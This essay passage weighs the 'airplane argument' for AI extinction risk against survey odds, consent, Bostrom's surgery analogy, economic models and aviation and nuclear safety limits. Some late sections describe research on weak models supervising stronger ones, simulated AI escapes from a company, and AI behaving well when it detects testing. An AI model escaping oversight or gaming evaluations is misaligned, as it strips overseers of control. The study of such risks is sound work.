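A forecaster could build a record on related questions, such as when AI will manage particular tasks. But the 2023 survey gives little reason for confidence in those forecasts either. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two events are almost the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues warn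 against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

### What the replies can rescue

Defenders of the odds can accept all of this and still say that somebody has to decide. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that policy is always a bet on the future. A government that lets companies build AI quickly is guessing that the danger is small, whether or not it writes down a number. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that nobody has an objective probability, but experts' estimates should still inform priorities.

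The reply is right that rejecting the 10 percent does not make the risk zero. A reader might think there is only a one-in-five chance that the experts' 10 percent can be trusted, and put the risk at 0.1 percent if it can't. Her overall estimate should then be a fifth of 10 percent plus four-fifths of 0.1 percent, or about 2 percent. Even after discounting the experts heavily, she is left with odds that Lord Strasburger would call unthinkable in aviation.

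Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the one-in-five figure. If experts' hunches are no better than anyone else's, she should give them no special weight and stay at 0.1 percent. Her answer depends almost entirely on how far she trusts the experts, which the calculation can't determine. The odds version of the argument was supposed to work whoever gave the number, but if the number needs an expert's authority behind it, the odds version becomes the engineers' version.

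Another reply is that if the critics are right that nobody can measure the risk from AI, that is one more reason not to go ahead. Passengers would also refuse to board a plane whose builders admitted that they could not estimate the chance of a crash.

Not being able to estimate a risk is alarming only if there is already some reason to think the disaster could happen. The argument works for planes because everybody knows they can crash, and because engineers can normally say how safe they are, so something has gone wrong when they can't. With a new technology, it is normal not to know the risk. Nobody had measured the chance that the first websites would end civilization, and nobody needed to, because there was no serious reason to expect it.

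For AI, that reason has to come from an account of how people could lose control of it, which van Erven found lacking in the survey, or from the fact that well-placed people are worried. The surveys provide some evidence of that worry. Grace points out that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true. The survey answers are rough, but they show that it was false.

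That is enough for the engineers' version, which can work with a rough figure. The airline-chief version and Russell's demand for proof of safety are unaffected because they never depended on the figure being right. The odds version is weakened most. It still supports the claim that the risk is probably not negligible, but it no longer supports the specific figure of 10 percent.

In the engineers' version of the argument, it might be better to ask whether the engineers would let the plane take off than how likely they think a crash is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A passenger can act on that without knowing anybody's p(doom), though some of those researchers may want to slow down because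 they worry about jobs or misinformation, not because they expect a crash.

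## Consent, benefits and the choice of staying on the ground

Premise 3 of the airplane argument, that developing AI is like boarding the plane in every respect that matters, is false if taken literally. A passenger can go home, she gains only a trip by flying, and nobody will put her on a different plane if she refuses to board. But some of these differences make the danger from AI harder to accept than the danger of flying, so each should be considered separately.

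### The passenger can decline

People can choose not to fly, but AI companies impose the risk of their technology on everyone. Someone who never uses AI and would vote against building superintelligence would still die if it caused human extinction.

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. He compared the death rates of various activities with what people spent on them or earned from them, and assumed that society had found an acceptable balance by trial and error. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing or hunting, about 1,000 times as great as imposed risks that bring the same benefit. By that ratio, a passenger who would board a plane with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing should tolerate an imposed risk of only 1 in 10 million.

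*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 1978 study, cast doubt on Starr's assumption. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high, and they did not reliably rate riskier activities as more beneficial. But when asked how risky each activity should be, they allowed more risk for those they considered more beneficial.

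The same researchers later suspected that people dislike imposed risks largely because of what often comes with them, such as unfairness and the potential for catastrophe. In a repeat of the 1978 survey almost 40 years later, people ranked the risks in practically the same order, but lack of choice and lack of control contributed more to their dread than before.

The figure of 1,000 is therefore unreliable. For extinction from AI, though, it hardly matters which of these features people object to, because the risk has all of them. It is imposed, catastrophic and beyond most people's control, and it is unfair if a few companies collect the profits. The airplane argument is stronger on consent than it looks, because a person who would refuse a 10 percent risk if given the choice has even more reason to object when somebody else takes it for her.

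### What staying at home is worth

Benefits and alternatives can count against the argument. Say that a safe arrival is worth *A* to a passenger, staying at home is worth *S*, and dying in a crash is worth 0. If the chance of a crash is *p*, boarding gives her *A* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth (1 − *p*)*A*. She should board only if that is more than *S*, which means only if

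*p* < 1 − *S*/*A*.

Suppose a healthy traveller will live another 40 years if she arrives safely. Missing the trip would be as bad for her as losing a year of life, so staying on the ground is worth 39 years. The highest risk of death she would accept is therefore 1 − 39/40, or 2.5 percent. Most trips matter far less. If missing the trip were only as bad as losing a week of life, her limit would be about 1 in 2,000.

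A dying man might board the plane to reach the only hospital that can cure him. He has 40 years to live with the cure and 1 year without it, so his limit is 1 − 1/40, or 97.5 percent. He can value his life as much as the traveller values hers and still accept a risk that she would refuse, because he has only a year to lose. By contrast, a Russian roulette player who survives is no better off than before, so *A* equals *S* and the limit is zero.

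At a 10 percent risk of death, boarding makes sense under the rule only if staying is worth less than 90 percent as much as arriving safely. Very few trips are that valuable, but AI might be, depending on what it would give people and what they would have without it.

The rule uses only averages, and people may reasonably care about more than that. In 1978 Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker found that patients facing lung cancer surgery were as concerned about dying during the operation as about its effect on their life expectancy. Patients like these would want better odds than the rule requires.

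### Bostrom's heart patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make people take extinction from AI seriously, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that humanity is less like a traveller deciding whether to fly than a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky bypass surgery. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

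His simplest calculation counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. Even if AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

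By the same rule, a 10 percent chance of killing everybody would be worth taking for an extra four and a half years of life each. Doubting that AI could stop ageing makes little difference. If there were only a 1 in 10 chance that a safe superintelligence would deliver the 1,400 years, and life otherwise went on as it does now, the highest acceptable risk would still be 77 percent.

The limits are this high because the calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately, although it is a fair bet by that way of counting. He therefore tries a version in which additional years gradually lose value, but the rate he takes from health economics would by itself lower the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent. He also considers the view that years beyond about 70 add little,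 which would favour waiting much longer. He rejects it because he thinks people are unenthusiastic about living to a great age mainly due to the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

Critics objected that Bostrom had left out the patient's wishes. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit complained that a utilitarian planner, rather than the patient, decides whether the surgery goes ahead. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that the analysis can inform it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström wrote that Bostrom says "not a word about consent." Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

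Surgery is a misleading comparison here because a heart patient risks only his own life. Building superintelligence would also risk the lives of healthy people, who have more to lose. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 60 years left could accept up to a 25 percent risk of death without lowering their life expectancy, while someone with 5 years left could accept up to 80 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner. Averaging across everyone hides the conflict. Fischhoff makes a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysis, which adds up total costs and benefits regardless of who bears the costs and who receives the benefits.

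A ban would also impose a decision on other people, since it would deny the operation to an old man who wanted to take the chance. But imposing a ban is easier to defend than imposing the risk, because we don't normally let a sick person endanger his healthy neighbours to save himself. One forum commenter suggested cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope that later medicine can revive them. This endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to build superintelligence later, but he thought the social obstacles to cryonics were formidable.

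Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by letting the powerful keep everybody else in permanent servitude. If a crash is worth −*L* instead of 0, the limit becomes (*A* − *S*)/(*A* + *L*). With Bostrom's lifespans, setting *L* at 1,400 good years would cut the limit from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he told Kulveit that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. But Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery metaphor without those caveats. The paper's abstract makes this easy because it compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification. In the version on his website, Bostrom also calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version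 he calls this only "plausible."

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Even if AI does nothing for lifespans, it could make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction that wealth would justify. He imagines AI that makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in each year that people use it. Someone acting for the whole of society decides when to switch it off, and people keep the wealth they have gained by then.

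The best time to stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones starts by assuming that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, which raises incomes about 55-fold and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra income loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when incomes are 57 percent higher and the total risk has reached about 4 percent.

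In both cases, richer people gain less from further growth and have more to lose by dying. They should stop accepting the risk when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the 10 percent growth is ten times the 1 percent risk. If extra income keeps much of its value as they get richer, they reach that point only when they are very rich.

Jones's assumptions also work with the break-even rule, which is closer to the airplane argument because it deals with a single gamble. Let *S* be the value of a year of life at today's income, which is 6, and let *A* be its value at the higher income. The highest acceptable risks are:

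| AI permanently multiplies incomes by | Each doubling adds the same well-being | Extra income loses value faster | Faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Any amount, however large | Up to 100% | 14% | 8% |

(In economists' terms, the three columns have a relative risk aversion of 1, 2 and 3.)

If each doubling of income adds the same well-being, AI that doubled everyone's income would justify a 10 percent chance of extinction. In the middle column, AI would have to triple incomes to justify that risk. In the last column, no amount of money would be enough, because people's lives are already so good that wealth cannot improve them by a ninth, the gain needed to offset the risk.

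Longer life is different, because being rich does not make people value another year of life less. Bostrom notes that when Jones allows AI to reduce deaths as well, the tolerable risk rises greatly. People who expect AI to bring mainly wealth could therefore still agree with the airplane argument. If they expect it to stop ageing, however, they will find it hard to reject AI at a 10 percent risk of extinction when the only alternative is never to build it.

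### Waiting for repairs

A passenger who refuses a dangerous plane usually still plans to fly again. If AI becomes safer while we wait, staying on the ground for now is worth much more than staying there forever. That makes *S* larger, which lowers the highest acceptable risk and strengthens the case for delay.

In Bostrom's model, waiting means that some people die before superintelligence can save them. He assumes a yearly chance of death of 2.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as each year of safety research lowers the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers it by only one percentage point, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If research halves the risk each year, the best choice is to wait about 19 months and launch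 when the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent.

The assumption about deaths makes these waits too short. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. In his model, about three times as many people die in the next year because everyone has the same yearly chance of death. In reality, most people alive today will die in old age, decades from now. With the real death rate, the model's optimal delay would be roughly four years in the case where it is now zero.

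Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added pauses to Jones's model. The original code contained an error, and the corrected version, released in 2025, found that pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late, when researchers have a finished system to test. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the technology quickly and then perhaps wait for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, writing that a pause might make sense "at the very end of the exponential" but is risky (Clark, 2026). Bostrom's approach will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Jacob Coxon that the danger begins inside the lab, because people would already be at risk when researchers began testing a finished superintelligence.

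Spending money can also reduce the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend. His valuation of life implies that the amount should be large, because removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about 2.4 years of consumption to someone with 40 years left.

### The people who are not on board

A plane crash kills the people on board, but their families and countries survive. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his calculation. Oliver Habryka objected in the forum discussion that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result.

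The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations count. A person who dies during a delay loses her chance of a longer life, but humanity can still build superintelligence later. The risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 percent a year, AI starts with a 10 percent risk of causing extinction, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving both dangers if it waits about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. In Bostrom's model, the best choice with the same starting risk and the same research progress is to launch immediately.

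Bostrom does not dispute this. He showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. He and Habryka disagree about how much society cares about future people. Habryka argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on managing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on the people they govern today. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about extinction in the plainest way did not find it uniquely bad.

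The airplane argument does not depend on whether future generations matter, because a passenger can refuse to board for her own sake. But for anyone who cares about future generations, comparing extinction to a plane crash understates how bad it is. Those generations would also benefit from a safe superintelligence, so building it late would serve their interests better than never building it.

### If somebody else will fly the plane

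Lord Markham opposed a one-sided moratorium because somebody else might build superintelligence anyway. The traveller faces a similar problem if, when she refuses to fly the plane herself, a less careful pilot may take off with her on board. A safe arrival is worth 40 to her, staying on the ground is worth 39 and a crash is worth 0. Her own flight has a 10 percent chance of crashing, so it is worth 36, and she would refuse it if there were no other pilot. His flight has a 15 percent chance of crashing, so it is worth 34. She should therefore fly the plane herself only if she thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that he will fly it otherwise.

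This is the strongest objection to one company or country stopping alone. It is much weaker against an agreement that also covers the careless pilot. Jones's model avoids the problem by having one person decide for everyone, an assumption that *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if!" Rivals may also accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. As a result, spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely.

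Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less cooperative countries, into secret programmes or into the military, and a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, but that pause would end when a competitor caught up, and he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. He thinks that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

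## Ten percent against the risks that regulators accept

No airline flies a plane with close to a 10 percent chance of crashing. From 2018 to 2022, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings on commercial flights worldwide, according to a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported by MIT News. A 10 percent chance of death is about 1.4 million times that risk.

Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, explains this measure as the chance that a boarding pass, picked at random from all those that passengers used in some period, belonged to someone who died on the flight. The risk varies widely around the worldwide average. From 2008 to 2014 it was 1 in 25 million in what Barnett calls the First World and 1 in 1 million in less developed countries. The imaginary plane is 100,000 times as dangerous as even a flight in the second group.

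### How many flights make 10 percent?

Evan Hubinger's 10 percent covers a decade, while a flight lasts a few hours, so the two are easier to compare over the same ten years. At a risk of death of 1 in 13.7 million per boarding, a person would have to take about 1.44 million flights in that time to run a 10 percent risk. That comes to 395 flights a day, or one every three to four minutes. (The total is slightly more than a tenth of 13.7 million because each flight adds risk only if the person has survived the earlier ones.)

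The result depends as much on the period as on the percentage. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers mentions a 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone within five years, which he says is not an extreme position in some circles. By contrast, the median estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was a 5 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years.

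| Stated odds | Flights a day with the same risk | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within 1 year | 3,950 | 10% |
| 30% within 5 years | 2,680 | 6.9% |
| 10% within 10 years | 395 | 1.05% |
| 10% within 100 years | 40 | 0.1% |
| 5% within 100 years | 19 | 0.05% |

The yearly risk in the last row is about four times an American's current risk of dying on the roads. It is the same risk as taking 19 flights a day, though the flights sound much more alarming.

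Many extinction odds come without a time period. The interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* lists 25 percent from Dario Amodei, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without a date for any of them. A speaker could compare Pichai's figure to the risk of taking 3,950 flights a day or 40, depending on the period they assume.

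The conversion also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the period. Hubinger fears systems that nobody has built yet, so on his view most of the risk would come later. If all the risk comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence, the length of the period doesn't matter and the right comparison is boarding one flight.

Regulators who certify aircraft designs measure risk per flight hour rather than per flight. In the United States and Europe, a manufacturer must show that each kind of failure that could destroy a large airliner is "extremely improbable," which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour. A ten percent risk of extinction spread over a decade is about 1.2 in a million per hour, or 1,200 times that limit.

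A different hourly limit leads to the opposite conclusion. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the physicist Max Tegmark's group at MIT, cites a US requirement that aircraft have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour. A 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade would easily meet that limit. But passengers spend only a few hours in the air, whereas people would be exposed to the danger from AI for all 87,660 hours of the decade. Someone who flew for that long at the permitted rate would have a 58 percent chance of dying.

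### What nuclear regulators allow

Limits for nuclear reactors are easier to compare with extinction odds because regulators state them per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals compare a plant's risks with those its neighbours already face. A plant should add no more than a thousandth to their risk of dying in an accident, and no more than a thousandth to their risk of dying of cancer. Engels and colleagues cite another limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. A 10 percent risk of extinction would meet that limit only if it were spread over more than 1,000 years.

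Stuart Russell starts from a much stricter figure, an acceptable meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million per year. He argues in the same interview that an acceptable chance of extinction must then be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He compares this with the odds given by company leaders and concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

Russell's multiple is correct if the risk from AI is 0.1 percent a year, or 10 percent over a century. If the leaders meant 10 percent over a decade, the multiple should be 1 million to 10 million. His arithmetic therefore favors the companies, but his starting point works against them, because his meltdown limit is 1,000 times as strict as the core damage limit. If he had started from the core damage limit and kept everything else the same, AI would still be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous.

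Russell also asks for extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, though it would kill vastly more people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, scales the limit by the number of deaths. Kent was responding to fears that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. He interprets British guidelines for nuclear waste sites as allowing at most a 1 in a million risk per year of killing about five people. If killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing five people 1.2 billion times over, the yearly risk of extinction should be far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, or one in a million billion. When Kent also counts the people who could live during the Earth's remaining billion years, the limit falls to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

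Critics told Kent that his standard ignored the benefits of experiments and would halt progress. He accepted part of the first criticism, replying that benefits may justify a risk but can't make it negligible. He answered the second by saying that nobody had seriously tried to meet such limits, and that more research before the collider started could have greatly reduced the uncertainty.

Some people argue instead that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks we already face. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. That rate would support the looser end of Russell's range, which is 10 million times as permissive as Kent's first limit.

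No regulator has settled what level of risk from AI is acceptable, and existing limits can change. Guerra and Khlaaf describe policy initiatives that would loosen nuclear safety thresholds so that companies could build plants faster. NDTV reported from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi that Russell has asked governments to choose limits for AI openly and to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence."

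### The Compton constant

A risk limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. Engels and colleagues propose the name *Compton constant* for the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. PC Gamer reported this as a call to require the calculation before anyone releases such an AI, but the paper makes the milder claim that better estimates would have important policy implications.

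The name comes from a story about the physicist Arthur Compton and the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some of the scientists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In the version that Engels and colleagues give, which they call apocryphal, Compton supported the test because he and his colleagues put the chance below 3 in 100,000.

Other versions give different numbers. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and wrote that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million," but that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million. The largest of the three figures is 90 times the smallest.

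None of these figures comes from the calculation. Physicists began working in 1942 on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the results in 1946, after the first atomic test. They compared the energy that nuclear reactions in hot air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even on assumptions that exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, so a fire could not sustain itself.

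According to their abstract, which Today I Found Out reprints in *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the ratio of energy losses to energy gains fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. They called this the "only disquieting feature." But reaching such temperatures would have taken much larger bombs than any then under consideration, and an effect that Compton had discovered years earlier would also have drained energy from the reaction.

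The figure of 1.6 is a safety factor, like that of a bridge that can carry 1.6 times its heaviest expected load, and it can't be converted into odds. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the three in a million "off the top of his head." Kent thinks Compton probably did give that figure, since Compton never corrected Buck.

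The 1946 report left slightly more room for doubt than Bethe did. Its conclusion mentions a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. Enrico Fermi took bets before the test on whether it would destroy the world, but he was joking, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). General Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people down.

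If Buck reported Compton accurately, he would have given up the atomic bomb, during a world war, rather than accept a 3 in a million chance of extinction. Ten percent is about 33,000 times that limit.

Nobody has an equation for AI like the one for burning nitrogen. Engels and colleagues instead had AI models play games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They estimated that if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, supervision would succeed in 52 percent of debates, barely better than a coin toss, and in 9 percent of simulated escapes from an AI company. They describe the games as simplified and hope that more realistic ones will give an estimate of the real danger. The estimated 91 percent failure rate in the escape game is therefore not a Compton constant, but unlike the survey answers, it comes from an experiment that others can repeat.

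They also show why the constant might not be enough on its own. If each new system has a probability *p* of escaping control for good, the chance of still being in control after *n* systems is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 10 percent, people are more likely than not to have lost control by the seventh system. An estimate of 10 percent for each system therefore implies a much higher total risk than an estimate of 10 percent for all of them together.

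### Learning from crashes

It may be unfair to hold AI to these limits, because aviation and nuclear power developed them through experience. Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft from accident records, which did not exist when the Wright brothers began flying. They started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then divided the resulting rate of one per 10 million hours among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure.

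Yann LeCun compares demands to work out the control of superintelligence now to asking people in 1925 to make long-distance passenger jets safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Jets became safe through decades of building, flying and improving them. Barnett's figures support him. Between 1968 and 1977, flying killed one passenger per 350,000 boardings, and it has become roughly twice as safe every decade since, according to MIT News. A regulator who had insisted on today's death rate in 1970 would have grounded the industry, and airlines could not have learned what made flying safer. Even so, boarding a plane in 1970 was about 35,000 times safer than boarding the imaginary plane with a ten percent risk of death.

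Aircraft engineers also know which events they are counting. Regulators can enforce a limit on engine fires because inspectors can recognize one. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard and asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad.

The reply to LeCun is that planes became safer because each crash left other people alive to investigate the wreckage and change the rules. After extinction, nobody would be left to do either. Russell makes the same point with his plane that never lands, and Engels and colleagues warn that we may get only one chance to control the first such systems. Nuclear limits allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage per reactor, which would mean one damaged core every 25 years across the world's roughly 400 reactors. People can accept that rate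 only because humanity would survive the accidents.

But engineers can also learn about risks without a disaster. They estimate whether a reactor meets the limit from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, rather than watching it for 10,000 years. AI could also fail in ways that people survive. Russell says the head of one AI company told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best we could hope for, because governments would not regulate without one.

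Regulators may be able to learn from failures less severe than extinction. The talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024) proposes requiring developers to prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. People would probably survive most violations of these rules, so regulators could count them as they count engine failures.

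How useful such a record would be depends on how AI becomes dangerous. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures will be a fair guide to the next one's, and LeCun's decades of refinement could work. If a system can suddenly do far more than its predecessors, or behaves well because it detects that people are testing it, a good record could be as misleading as using a plane's record on the runway to judge its safety in flight.

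Companies object that they can't make any confident statements about the safety of their systems. Russell blames their choice of technology. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the rules. The comparison is a little unfair to the breeders, since the first aeroplane makers couldn't have proved that their machines were safe either. A government could still let those makers learn by trying, because an early crash killed only the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground.

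## Listing AI with nuclear war and pandemics

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories say that lowering the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't include an estimate of the odds, while the airplane argument requires at least a rough one.

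### Who signed it and why it is so short

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign, nor did the leaders of Meta, where he then worked.

Some signatories work on the dangers that the statement compares AI to. Angela Kane was the United Nations' high representative for disarmament, and Christine Parthemore runs an institute on strategic weapons. Professors who study pandemics also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Someone who has spent a career on nuclear weapons is well placed to notice if a comparison trivializes them. But, as with the insiders who speak out, those who disagreed could leave their names off.

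Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It collected more than 31,000 signatures, but CIO Dive reports that it fell flat because some executives found it vague and others saw it as symbolic. The May statement does not call for a pause, law or treaty, so people who disagree about those measures could still sign it.

The center explained its purpose in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who has kept quiet for fear of ridicule can speak more easily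 once she has seen Hinton's name on the statement and knows that her colleagues have seen it too.

### What "alongside" claims

A risk comparison can make a claim about size, acceptability or priority, and the signatories' claim is about priority. They give no probability or date, and they do not say whether AI should rank above or below pandemics. They could hardly have agreed on a probability. Shendruk's list of the odds of doom given by people in the industry shows two signatories far apart, with Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, at over 80 percent and Sam Altman of OpenAI merely above zero.

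The wording implies some minimum probability, since someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a billion would have no reason to call the risk a global priority. It also implies that people can reduce the risk. But someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and thinks research could halve it can sign as honestly as Hendrycks.

The sentence specifies an outcome for AI, extinction, but names only the hazard for pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison therefore depends on what the reader pictures for those two. COVID-19 killed about one person in a thousand, while a nuclear winter would be much closer to extinction.

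Many people took the statement as a claim about the size of the risk. The center encouraged this by putting "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release. Engadget also turned the statement into a comparison of size in its headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, and TechTarget wrote that the statement "bluntly equates" the dangers. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war.

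Other leaders kept the original wording. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union speech that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in October, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety, and added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now. His two statements are consistent, because a government can take a risk seriously without expecting it soon, as governments do when they store smallpox vaccine.

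### Known dangers and a new one

One objection is that people know how nuclear weapons and diseases kill, but nobody has seen AI do anything comparable. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, made a version of this objection in *Existential Risk?* (2023), the week after the statement. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He recognized risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power.

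Ng also cited an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen argues that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng gave examples such as the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. But we can learn little about a new warning from a collection of foolish ones, since people also warned, correctly, about asbestos and leaded petrol.

Hendrycks addressed the question of how AI could cause disaster in an email to CBS MoneyWatch. Bova quotes the email in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Hendrycks described "numerous pathways", including the use of AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Those weapons would kill people through disease, which is a familiar cause of death.

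The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities. An epidemic is far from extinction, but the answers show that the risks from AI and pandemics overlap, so adding them together would count an epidemic made with AI twice.

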